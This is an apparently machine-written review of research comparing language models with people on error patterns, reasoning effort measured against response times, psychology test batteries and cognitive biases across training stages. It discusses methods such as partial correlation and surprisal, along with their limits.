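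They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. The evidence is much more direct for models, because researchers can switch off the part of a model involved in pattern matching but can't switch off the corresponding part of a person.

The most accurate models matched people less well. DeepSeek-R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and both avoided mistakes that people often made. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes models less humanlike, because these models also differ from Gemma in size, training data and much else, and their higher accuracy alone would probably weaken the match. DeepSeek-R1 was still sensitive to what people find difficult, since it wrote longer reasoning traces on questions that more people got wrong.

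The 46 models include several pairs of base and post-trained versions, and three successive post-training checkpoints of one OLMo 2 model. Researchers could therefore use the same questions to compare training stages in a more controlled way.

### Reading charts

Models and people appear less similar when reading charts. In *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*, Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) assembled 851 questions from six tests, five of them designed for people. They gave every question ten times to each of eight models that accept images, all of them now old. They then correlated how often each model answered each question correctly with how often people did.

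On every test, even the model that came closest to people fell far short of the noise ceiling. The comparison includes only questions for which the model gave a usable answer. GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, came closest on three of the tests. Its correlation with people was 0.63 on one, against a ceiling of 0.99, and 0.43 on another, against a ceiling of 0.89. On the third, which had only 13 questions, the correlation was just 0.21, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Other models came closest on the remaining three tests, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.51.

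Verma and colleagues used the reliability of the human data as the ceiling instead of the square root of that reliability, so the true ceilings are slightly higher. A ceiling of 0.89 should be about 0.94, which makes the gap a little larger.

The models often failed to give a usable answer, meaning a number or a listed option. One gave a usable answer only 32% of the time, and the best did so 83% of the time. Verma and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with every unusable answer marked wrong. GPT-4V was then closest to people on all six tests, but its correlations still ranged only from 0.21 to 0.55, so the gap between models and people doesn't depend on how the researchers treated unusable answers.

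As in the everyday reasoning study, similarity was clearer in broad averages than in individual questions. Verma and colleagues grouped the questions by task, such as reading off a value or judging a trend, and by answer format. Across the resulting six averages, GPT-4V's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.94, but a high correlation across so few points is weak evidence. When they grouped the questions by type of graph instead, the correlation was 0.40 and not statistically significant. Reporting only category averages could easily overstate how far a model shares people's mistakes.

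In this study, the models were mostly less accurate than people, so superhuman accuracy can't explain the mismatch. Verma and colleagues note that recent models solve many complex chart problems correctly, but say it is unclear whether they do so in a humanlike way.

### Different mistakes on the same items

A model and a person can find the same items difficult and still fail in different ways. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) compared the naming errors of LLaVA 1.6, an open model that accepts images, with those of 88 people who had aphasia, a language disorder, after a stroke. The patients named 175 pictures in repeated sessions. The intact model's accuracy on each picture correlated only weakly with the patients' (a rank correlation of 0.13). The researchers then damaged the model by adding random noise to its weights, and collected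 about 37 million naming attempts at different levels and locations of damage. The rank correlation rose to 0.50.

Yang and colleagues predicted that the model's errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", would occur on the same pictures as the patients'. They didn't expect this for errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat", because the model chooses among words and pieces of words and has no stage that assembles speech sounds. The results largely supported the prediction. The correlation was 0.32 for errors of meaning, 0.11 for similar-sounding words and 0.08 for invented words unrelated to the target, and the last two didn't differ reliably from zero. Invented words that resembled the target also matched, at 0.35, but the researchers had made no prediction about them.

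Yang and colleagues also compared the most frequent type of error on each picture. Leaving aside failures to respond, the patients' most frequent type never matched the model's. On difficult pictures, patients tended to produce similar-sounding words or distorted versions of the right one, while the model gave no answer or an unrelated invented word. The correlation between patients and model in which pictures were difficult rose from 0.42 for short names to 0.66 for long ones, but their responses became less similar in type. The researchers suggest that patients can get partway through the sounds of a long word, whereas the model's output breaks down altogether.

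Adding noise to a model's weights is very different from post-training, so this study isn't evidence about drift. But the same mismatch could occur when comparing two checkpoints with people. If researchers recorded only which pictures each solver got right, they would find moderate similarity and miss that the solvers failed in different ways.

### When few mistakes remain

Measures based on mistakes become harder to use as models improve. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 100 film stills of complicated social situations and 100 ordinary photographs. On the film stills, the four oldest models' descriptions were much less accurate than even the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while the five newer models' descriptions were about as accurate as the best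 human ones. The newer models almost never overlooked, misidentified or invented objects, and they rarely left out important objects they had recognised.

Murlidaran and Eckstein also used a test that works even when the model makes no mistakes. They covered about a third of each image, in three different positions, and measured how much each covering changed people's and models' descriptions, which showed which parts of the image mattered most to each. The newer models still occasionally relied on different parts than people did. The test can detect only large differences because it uses only three positions per image. Researchers could apply the same idea to text by removing one piece of information from a problem at a time. They could then compare an early and a late checkpoint with people, even if the late one answered every original question correctly.

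## Whether the same problems are hard for models and for people

A model that makes almost no mistakes may still write much more before answering some questions than others. Researchers can then check whether people also take longer on those questions.

### Measuring difficulty

Researchers measure how hard each problem is for people and for the model, then correlate the two measures across problems. They can use error rates or response times for people, and error rates, the number of tokens in the reasoning trace, or the probability given to the correct answer for the model. They usually take logarithms of response times and token counts, because a few very large values would otherwise dominate the correlation.

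*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) compared the error rates of people and DeepSeek-R1 on 160 puzzles about everyday events. The puzzles test abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation. Each gives the beginning and end of a short story, and the solver chooses which of two events better explains what happened in between. People were right 82.5% of the time on the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 solved, but 47.8% of the time on those it missed, slightly worse than guessing.

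High accuracy weakens this comparison too, but a model's answer probabilities may still vary when its errors are rare. These probabilities are also available for base models, which don't reliably write out their reasoning. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, describes earlier work on logic problems in which language models were more confident on the items that people answered faster. Confidence was the gap between the log probabilities of the model's top two answers.

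A related measure is entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible answers. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* used a statistical model to predict nearly four million response times in psychology experiments from entropy. It explained 75% of the variance with entropies from Llama, an open language model, and 87% with those from Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on people's choices in such experiments. Both figures include variance explained by stable differences, such as some participants being slower than others, so entropy alone explains less.

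### Text length and task type

Longer problems take people longer to read, and a model may write more about them simply because there are more details to restate. In Arthur's experiment, puzzle length correlated with people's response time at 0.67. A model and people could therefore seem to find the same puzzles hard only because those puzzles are longer.

Researchers can remove this effect with a partial correlation. They predict response time from text length, predict trace length from text length, and correlate what is left over. If *h* is response time, *m* is the length of the model's trace and *t* is text length, the result is

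(*r*ₕₘ − *r*ₕₜ*r*ₘₜ) / √((1 − *r*ₕₜ²)(1 − *r*ₘₜ²))

Suppose text length correlates with response time at 0.67, as it did for Arthur, and with trace length at 0.60. Controlling for text length would then reduce a raw correlation of 0.40 between response time and trace length to about zero, because 0.67 × 0.60 is about 0.40. It would reduce a raw correlation of 0.60 to 0.33.

Mixing different types of task can also mislead. Suppose four sums take people 4, 4, 6 and 6 seconds and take a model 100, 200, 100 and 200 tokens, and four grid puzzles take ten times as many seconds and tokens. Within each type, the correlation between response time and trace length is zero. Across all eight problems, the logarithms of response time and trace length correlate at 0.94. This correlation arises only because puzzles take both people and the model longer than sums do, and trace length still doesn't predict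 which sums people find harder.

### Response times and reasoning tokens

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) made the best-known comparison of human response times with models' reasoning traces in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. They used seven types of problem: arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgments about causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and five other open models gave similar results.

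Within each of the seven problem types, the correlation between people's response times and the number of reasoning tokens models used ranged from 0.34 to 0.89, with an average of 0.57. Between the averages for each type, the correlation was 0.97. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that arithmetic took the least effort and ARC puzzles the most, for both people and models.

The figure of 0.97 is high, but it is based on only seven points. People also have to fill in the answer to an ARC puzzle cell by cell, so they spend part of their time on something other than reasoning. The correlations within each type are better evidence that models and people find the same problems hard.

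Arthur chose story puzzles to rule out another shortcut. Some forms of syllogism are harder than others, and a model could have learned to write more about the hard forms without searching any more for the answer. The story puzzles have no such formal markers of difficulty. After Arthur removed the effect of text length, trace length still correlated with response time for all seven reasoning models, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.55. The best model explained about 35% of the variance that a perfect model could have.

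The reasoning models' advantage over an ordinary model was less clear. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't produce a separate reasoning trace, reached 0.20 when Arthur prompted it to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These correlations come from a single run of each model, with the most probable token chosen at every step. When Arthur sampled tokens according to their probabilities and averaged 25 runs, the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Averaging probably removed noise in the model's data. A comparison of two checkpoints should therefore average many runs of each, or the checkpoint with more variable traces will look less humanlike than it is.

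Davidson extended the comparison to a task with no correct answer. 1,854 people saw pairs of invented social media posts and chose which was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31% longer than on other pairs and the models wrote 51% to 306% more reasoning tokens.

For single decisions, response time and trace length correlated at 0.15 to 0.19. When Davidson averaged over all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. Averaging over random groups of the same size gave correlations about as low as those for single decisions, so averaging alone didn't cause the rise.

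Much of the weakness in the correlation for single decisions seems to come from noise in the human data, so this may not be another case of a match between types and almost none within them. Only one person judged each pair, which made the single response times extremely noisy. When Davidson used a much finer grouping, with about six pairs in each of 4,284 groups, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.41, close to the noise ceiling of 0.43.

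### A task where the match disappears

In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), Chen, Loca and colleagues found no general relationship between people's response times and the number of reasoning tokens models used. They tested invented words that look Italian, such as "mesetta". In one experiment, participants saw a real word and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Sixty Italian speakers took part in each experiment.

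Chen and colleagues recorded the reasoning tokens of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini under two prompts, which gave eight correlations with response time. Only one was significant, at 0.28 for o4-mini. Eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time even if no relationship existed.

Small samples may be part of the explanation. Each experiment had 50 items, so a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and the correlations for two of Arthur's seven reasoning models fell below that. But DeepSeek-R1's four correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.21, which gives little sign of a consistent relationship that a larger study would have confirmed.

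The lack of a correct answer can't be the whole explanation either, since Davidson's task also had no correct answer. More likely, the models don't pick up on what makes these items easy or hard for people. Italian speakers can use familiar letter patterns to guess the meaning of an invented word, but a language model receives the word in chunks of letters that may not match those patterns. GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which preserves an Italian suffix, but splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe".

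The models' choices fit this explanation. When both options were invented words, only one of the five models agreed with people more often than chance: Minerva, whose training data was largely Italian. A much simpler program that represents words by their overlapping letter sequences agreed with people 66% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that the other models' mostly English training data may also have contributed to their low agreement with people.

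The match between people's response times and the length of a model's traces seems to depend on whether both respond to the same features of a problem. For example, both can respond to two posts being equally offensive or to a sum having more numbers in it. If training changed which features a model responds to, the match could change even if the model still wrote more on the problems that were hard for it.

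### Surprisal and reading times

Long before language models wrote reasoning traces, psycholinguists compared them with people by using reading times. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is in its context, as the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to it:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*(word | preceding words)

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. People tend to read words with higher surprisal more slowly. Researchers test a model by measuring how much adding its surprisal values improves a prediction of reading times based on simpler factors, such as word length and frequency.

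Davidson recounts that better language models at first also predicted reading times better. The trend then reversed. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, found that larger models predicted text better but reading times worse. The larger models assigned too little surprisal to words such as names, which still slowed people down. In 2024, Oh, Yue and Schuler traced much of the problem to rare words, which larger models predict more accurately than a human reader could.

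As with test accuracy, the match gets worse because the model outperforms people, here at predicting the next word. A base model can therefore become less humanlike on this measure before post-training begins.

Post-training can lower the fit further. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2024), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, found that instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to follow users' requests, often predicted reading times worse than base models did. Some prompts improved the predictions, but small base models still did better.

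That result concerns expectations about text, which may have little to do with how a model solves problems. Instruction tuning teaches a model to write good answers, so the probability it gives to a word may no longer reflect how likely a person is to write that word in an ordinary article. The logic problems that are hard for people could still be hard for the model. To learn whether post-training affects problem solving, researchers need to measure how hard actual problems are for the model.

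### Models that imitate reasoning traces

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, did this for distillation, a kind of supervised fine-tuning. They tested DeepSeek-R1, six smaller models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces, and six corresponding instruction-tuned models. They used six of de Varda and colleagues' tasks, leaving out ARC, and averaged the correlation between response time and the number of tokens.

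| Model or group | Average correlation with response time |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.56 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.53 |
| Distilled models | 0.34 |

The distilled models were more accurate on average than the instruction-tuned ones (90% versus 86%), but their effort followed human difficulty less closely. Hu and colleagues conclude that humanlike effort emerges from reinforcement learning and that imitation does not transfer it.

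The second half of this conclusion has better support than the first. DeepSeek-R1 did only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3, and it is far larger than any of the distilled models. DeepSeek-R1's training also included supervised examples as well as reinforcement learning. In addition, the researchers counted only the tokens in the reasoning trace for the distilled models, but those in the whole response for the instruction-tuned models.

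Hu and colleagues attribute the weaker match to "linear inflation", meaning that distillation made responses about 2.44 times as long whatever the problem. This can't be the full explanation, because multiplying every token count by 2.44 adds the same constant to every logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The match could only have weakened if responses grew by different proportions on different problems. By the same reasoning, longer traces during reinforcement learning don't by themselves make a model's effort less humanlike.

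Davidson calls for more controlled comparisons between models trained from the same base model with and without reinforcement learning. These could show whether the match depends on imitating worked examples or also arises when training rewards only correct answers.

### From matching effort to matching procedure

Even if such a comparison found a close match after reinforcement learning, it would not show that the model solves problems as people do, because some problems take more steps than others for almost any solver. For example, two different sorting methods will both take longer with a hundred items than with ten.

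People also adjust their effort to how much they stand to gain from it. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane et al., 2025) studied over 12 million games and found that players spent longer on positions where further thought was more useful. A model rewarded for correct answers might learn to do the same, even if it evaluated positions in a way no player would recognise.

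De Varda and colleagues largely accept this. In their replies to critics, as summarised in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026), they say the match concerns how solvers allocate effort, and they don't claim that models and people use the same algorithm.

The number of steps can still help identify a procedure if researchers compare problems for which the procedures differ on whether one problem needs more steps than the other. For example, 5 + 5 takes more counts than 9 + 1 with the min strategy, but the same number when a child counts from one. Comparing 2 + 1 with 5 + 4 would not distinguish the two procedures, because both take longer on 5 + 4.

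Hu and Wang tested two open reasoning models from OpenAI on easier and harder arithmetic problems, such as sums of two numbers and sums of three. The models wrote more on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Most of these results are weak evidence about what procedure the models use, since adding a third number means more work for nearly any solver.

They also found that sums that involved carrying took people significantly longer when the problem was in numerals, but not when it was in words, and that the larger model showed the same pattern. This might be evidence of a shared procedure, but a significant effect in one format and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the two effects differ.

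It is also unclear how much of a reasoning trace reflects work that the model needed to do. Critics of de Varda and colleagues changed the reasoning-effort setting of one of the models and found little effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also pointed to long traces for trivial problems such as 2 + 2. Hu and Wang found that changing the same setting hardly affected the match with people, and took this as a sign that the match is robust. But changing the setting also had little effect on the length of the traces, and almost none in arithmetic, so it was a weak test of robustness.

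The length of a model's trace may partly depend on how familiar the problem is. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small model from scratch to solve mazes by imitating the written steps of a standard search algorithm. They could run the algorithm themselves, so they knew how many steps each maze required. Trace length roughly followed this number on new mazes of the kind used in training, but not on mazes with a very different structure. On open grids without walls, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and sometimes kept writing until it reached its length limit.

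This model learned only by imitation, so the result may not apply to models trained by reinforcement learning. But those models also don't always write more when a problem needs more steps. According to The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens to square a number than to add numbers and square the sum.

Researchers can also look beyond the overall match by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed data from de Varda and colleagues and from the human studies they used. Models tended to write more on the ARC puzzles that took people longer, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But on the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models wrote longer traces when they failed than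 when they succeeded.

Many of the people who failed seem to have given up. In the fastest quarter of failed attempts, the median participant made 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models seem to have kept going without making progress. Their failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", than successful traces of similar length.

The same difference between people and models appeared on the intuitive problems. The evidence on relational reasoning was mixed, and each model made only five to eight errors on these problems. Each model attempted each problem only once, so Wang had to compare different models on the same problem instead of repeated attempts by one model.

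Even a clear difference in when people and models give up may come from the circumstances of the test. A study participant may abandon a hopeless puzzle out of boredom or because of other plans, while a model has no comparable reason to stop unless its training penalises long traces. Researchers could pay people to persist, or train a model with a penalty for length, and see whether the difference shrinks. They could also compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with people, which might show a change in when the model stops working on a problem even if the overall correlation with response times stayed the same.

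## Batteries of psychology experiments

Response times and error rates show which problems are hard for people, but often not why. To find out why, psychologists run experiments that change one feature of a task, and researchers can run the same experiments on a language model. A battery is a fixed set of these experiments that researchers give to many models.

### Turning an experiment into text

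The n-back task, for example, is a standard test of working memory. A person sees letters one at a time and decides whether each one matches the letter *n* steps earlier. In 2-back, the third letter of G, V, G is a match. To test a model, researchers write out the instructions, often add a solved example, and send one letter per message. The model replies "match" or "no match".

The simplest comparison with people is overall accuracy. Researchers can also compare how performance differs between conditions. For example, some of the letters are lures, which match a recent letter at the wrong distance, such as one or three steps back. People wrongly report a match more often for lures than for other non-matching letters, and psychologists call this difference the lure effect.

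A model can show the same difference between conditions as people do but have very different error rates. Suppose a person wrongly reports a match for 20% of lures and 7% of ordinary non-matching letters, and a model does so for 46% and 33%. Both have a lure effect of 13 percentage points, but the model makes nearly five times as many errors on the ordinary letters. Researchers therefore also need to compare the error rate in each condition. If the experiment includes confidence ratings, they can also check whether confidence is higher for correct answers.

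A low score may only mean that the model misunderstood the instructions. An earlier study concluded from GPT-3.5's n-back scores that its working memory holds about three items, much like a person's. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, questioned this by having models name the earlier letter before judging whether the current letter matched it. On 2-back, the weakest model named the correct letter only 9% of the time. It nearly always named the letter one step back, as if the task were 1-back. Mid-scoring models, including GPT-3.5, tended to start with the right task and drift towards an easier one as their errors accumulated. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, named the right letter 99% of the time. With worked examples of the easier versions, it judged 85% of letters correctly on 10-back.

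If a later checkpoint does better than an earlier one on 2-back, it may simply have learned to follow the instructions.

### CogBench and CogBattery

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) gave 35 models, all now old, seven experiments on learning and decision-making. It scored each model's performance and, separately, its behavior on ten metrics such as risk-taking and exploration. In one task with two slot machines, most of the well-known models earned more than people did but explored less. Some of the same researchers later turned to predicting people's individual responses, with Centaur and the Psych-201 dataset.

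On the ten metrics, models with preference training were on average 11.7% closer to people than models without it. This is weak evidence about the effect of preference training, because the two groups also differed in size and developer. Comparing LLaMA-2-70 with its chat version is more informative. The two scored equally well on a task in which each pump of a balloon raises both the prize and the risk of losing it, but one always took the risk and the other never did, and people typically do neither.

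Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *CogBattery*. They gave text versions of 13 tasks to 54 open-weight (downloadable) models from 23 families, with between 0.36 and 141 billion parameters. The tasks covered working memory, control of automatic responses, memory for words and stories, reasoning about other people's beliefs, and judging one's own accuracy. For each task, Hou and colleagues used human data from the original study, so they could compare model and human errors in each condition.

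| Measure | People | Average of models |
|---|---|---|
| False "match" on ordinary letters in 2-back | 7% | 33% |
| Stroop accuracy when word and colour agree | 98% | 93% |
| Stroop accuracy when they conflict | 93% | 56% |
| Accuracy on two-choice questions | 72% | 66% |
| Stated confidence on those questions | 79% | 86% |

In 2-back, the models showed the same lure effect as people, but they also gave far more false alarms on ordinary letters than people did, an excess that appeared in 39 of the 54 models. The models barely distinguished true matches from lures, reporting a match only 5 percentage points more often for true matches, compared with 37 points for people. Only the three models that wrote a reasoning trace before answering did better than people on this measure. The shared lure effect is therefore poor evidence that most of these models do the task as people do.

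In the Stroop task, people name the colour a word is printed in, so the correct answer for "red" in blue ink is "blue". In the text version, a written label gives the colour. Accuracy fell by 5 points in people and 37 points in models when the word and the colour conflicted. On those trials, models answered with the word itself 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

Hou and colleagues measured how well a solver's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Their measure, type-2 AUROC, is the probability that the solver was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence unrelated to correctness scores 0.5. People scored 0.71 and the models 0.57.

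The models' answer probabilities were more informative than their stated confidence. In the 41 models for which Hou and colleagues could compare the two properly, the probabilities scored 0.76. The gap between people and models therefore seems to come from how models report confidence. In a separate task, models could bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 37 of the 54 always made the same bet. Hou and colleagues then retested 51 models with the bets labelled A and B, and swapped the labels. Thirty models kept choosing the same letter at least 90% of the time, so the bets mostly reflected a preference for a label.

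Larger models were not consistently closer to people. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, conflict in the Stroop task lowered accuracy by only about 4 points more than it did in people. But in 2-back, their false alarm rate exceeded people's by 35 points, compared with 26 for all models, although the estimate for so few models is imprecise. Larger models can also differ from people by doing better. In a task that required responding to one colour and holding back for another, people responded 21% of the time when they should have held back, while the nine larger models never did.

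It is also unclear whether the tasks measure the same abilities in models as in people. Hou and colleagues tested whether a model's scores on tasks of the same kind, such as the working memory tasks, helped predict each other. About 15% of all possible ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes predicted the scores at least as well as grouping them by kind. A better n-back score at a later checkpoint therefore isn't good evidence that the model's "working memory" has improved.

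Some of the differences between people and models come from converting the experiments to text. In the n-back task, the earlier letters stayed visible to the models, so they had to find the right letter in the text, while people had to remember it. Models recalled 13.5 words from a list of 16 on the first attempt, compared with 7.2 for people, but the list was still visible to the models. The models also had no time limit, and the text version of the Stroop task can't measure how much conflict slows a response.

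Hou and colleagues didn't give the text versions to people. Following Firestone's advice to put the same limits on people and models, researchers could test people on 2-back with all the earlier letters in view. If people still gave few false alarms, the change of format could not explain the gap between people and models.

The results also give little evidence of how much a model's answers vary or how reasoning models behave. Hou and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most probable token at each step, and took one answer per question. All but three of the models answered without a reasoning trace.

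### Biases that appear and disappear

Some questions tend to lead people to a particular wrong answer. For example, if a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave after 60 days, when was the cave half full? Many people say after 30 days, but the right answer is 59. In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave people and ten OpenAI models 150 questions of this kind.

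| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The earliest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. As models improved, they gave the tempting wrong answers more often than people do, and then these errors largely disappeared. Written reasoning was not the main cause of this improvement, because ChatGPT-4 still answered 88% correctly when told not to explain its answers.

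In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) seem to have found the opposite, that instruction tuning strengthens biases. One bias they tested is the certainty effect. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. But between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, most choose the chance of $4,000. The bias score is the share of choices for the $3,000 option when it is certain, minus the share when it is not. It rose from 0.00 in the original GPT-3 to 0.67 in davinci-003, and from 0.03 to 0.29 in Mistral, a smaller open model. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, also rose in both, but the results for a third bias were mixed.

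The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both found strong human-type errors in Davinci-003, which had already gone through instruction tuning and preference training. The errors that later disappeared were on questions with a single correct answer, while a choice between gambles depends partly on preference.

The increase may also partly reflect how Itzhak and colleagues scored the models. They compared the probabilities of the possible answers for base models, but usually read the written answer for tuned models. A base model's score of zero is also ambiguous, because a model that ignored the question would score zero too.

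Post-training doesn't always strengthen biases. In a later study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) found that fine-tuning moved the certainty effect in OLMo-7B from 0.00 to −0.13, opposite to the direction seen in humans. One form of belief bias rose from 0.00 to 0.53, while another fell from 0.04 to −0.32. The researchers also swapped fine-tuning datasets between models and measured 32 biases. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. They concluded that pretraining is the main source of the biases. But the OLMo scores show that fine-tuning can still greatly change the strength of a particular bias, and even its direction.

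Fine-tuning may also introduce biases that people don't have. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that chatbots favoured inaction in moral dilemmas even more than people did. Unlike people, most of the chatbots also tended to answer "no", so their advice could flip when the question was worded the opposite way. A comparison of models with and without fine-tuning suggested that fine-tuning was the source of both biases.

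### Reasoning models

Psychologists often attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower deliberation can correct. If a reasoning trace works like deliberation, models that reason for longer should be less biased. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 management decisions covering six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and a version with a biasing detail, such as an irrelevant number. Seven models answered each version ten times, on a scale with *n* options. The bias score is

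*s* = *k*(*μ*ₜ − *μ*₀) / (*n* − 1)

where *μ*ₜ and *μ*₀ are the average answers to the biased and neutral versions, and *k* is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the human direction.

Reasoning models were no less biased than matched models that answered directly. For example, the average size of the bias was 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reliable difference. Longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias in any model, but the test was limited because Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620 reasoning tokens and GPT-5.1 used about 117 regardless of the limit Kraishan set.

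Only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, clearly went in the human direction. Its average score was 0.16, or about 1.6 steps on an 11-point scale. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses, was reversed, at −0.34. Three other biases leaned opposite to the human direction in all seven models, but the evidence is weaker because each was tested with only five decisions. Kraishan took the human direction from a benchmark and did not test people on the same decisions, so the scores can't show whether the models' anchoring was as strong as people's.

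The reversals may not hold for other tasks. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that models' answers to questions about preferences became more humanlike as the models became larger or more advanced.

Reasoning can also improve performance without removing a bias. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) used a game in which the solver must discover a hidden rule by proposing examples to test. People tend to propose examples that fit their current guess, even though examples that don't fit are often more informative. Three sizes of the Qwen3 model found the rule more often with reasoning switched on, but they did not propose relatively more examples that didn't fit their guess.

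In another case, reasoning models were closer to people. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* compared how readily models and people believe statements, regardless of whether they are true. Reasoning models believed them less readily than other models did, but still more readily than people.

The errors that remain in stronger models may be more humanlike. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 383 logic problems for which a psychological theory predicts people's fallacies. The share of a model's errors that matched the predicted fallacies rose with the model's strength.

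### Rerunning a battery at every checkpoint

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tested four checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, one from the end of each training stage. They asked every checkpoint the same 4,442 open questions, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", 30 times each, and counted the questions on which it gave the same answer more than 65% of the time. The share of such questions rose from 17.8% for the base model to 35.8% after supervised fine-tuning, 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. The model's answers became less varied, but without human data we can't tell whether they became less humanlike.

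Trick questions such as the one about the bats are poorly suited to tracking a model through all of training. An early pretraining checkpoint would probably fail to understand them, as the earliest GPT models did, and a late one would get nearly all of them right. Text versions of false-belief tests are also too easy. People got 98% of these questions right, and depending on the presentation, between 16 and 34 of Hou and colleagues' models got all 14 main questions right.

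The n-back task is more flexible because researchers can increase *n* as the model improves. They can also run it without relying on a checkpoint's ability to follow a chat format. Hu and Lewis gave models complete sequences of answers that were correct for 1-back, 2-back or 3-back, and measured which sequence each model assigned the highest probability. The same method should work for a base model if the prompt includes a solved example. It would also show whether a checkpoint was attempting the right task.

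Researchers can also read confidence from each checkpoint's answer probabilities. They would need harder questions for later checkpoints, because the confidence measure is undefined if a model makes no mistakes.

Choices between gambles, and estimates that an irrelevant number might influence, are probably the best tasks to repeat at every checkpoint, because a model can't reach a ceiling on accuracy when there is no correct answer. Researchers would have to score all the checkpoints the same way and vary the order of the options, since a preference for one label could otherwise look like a bias. They should also include some obvious choices, such as a certain $3,000 against a certain $2,000. If a checkpoint chooses at random between these, its lack of a certainty effect isn't evidence of how it weighs risk.

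## Predicting people's responses before and after post-training

Researchers running a battery of experiments usually compare averages, such as how often people and a model choose a guaranteed $3,000. A more demanding test is whether the model can predict what one particular person did on each trial. This test produces the same kind of score for experiments that otherwise have little in common. It also suits base models, because they only have to continue a text.

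### Scoring a participant's session

Researchers write out a participant's whole session as text, including the instructions, what appeared on the screen and every response. In one experiment, participants saw compound words and pressed E if the word existed in English or R if it didn't. One participant wrongly pressed R for "seaplane", so a model that was certain of the correct answer would score badly on that trial.

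At each response, researchers record the probability that the model gave to what the participant did, then add the response to the text and move on to the next trial. They average the negative log-likelihood over all *N* responses:

−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(response | transcript so far)

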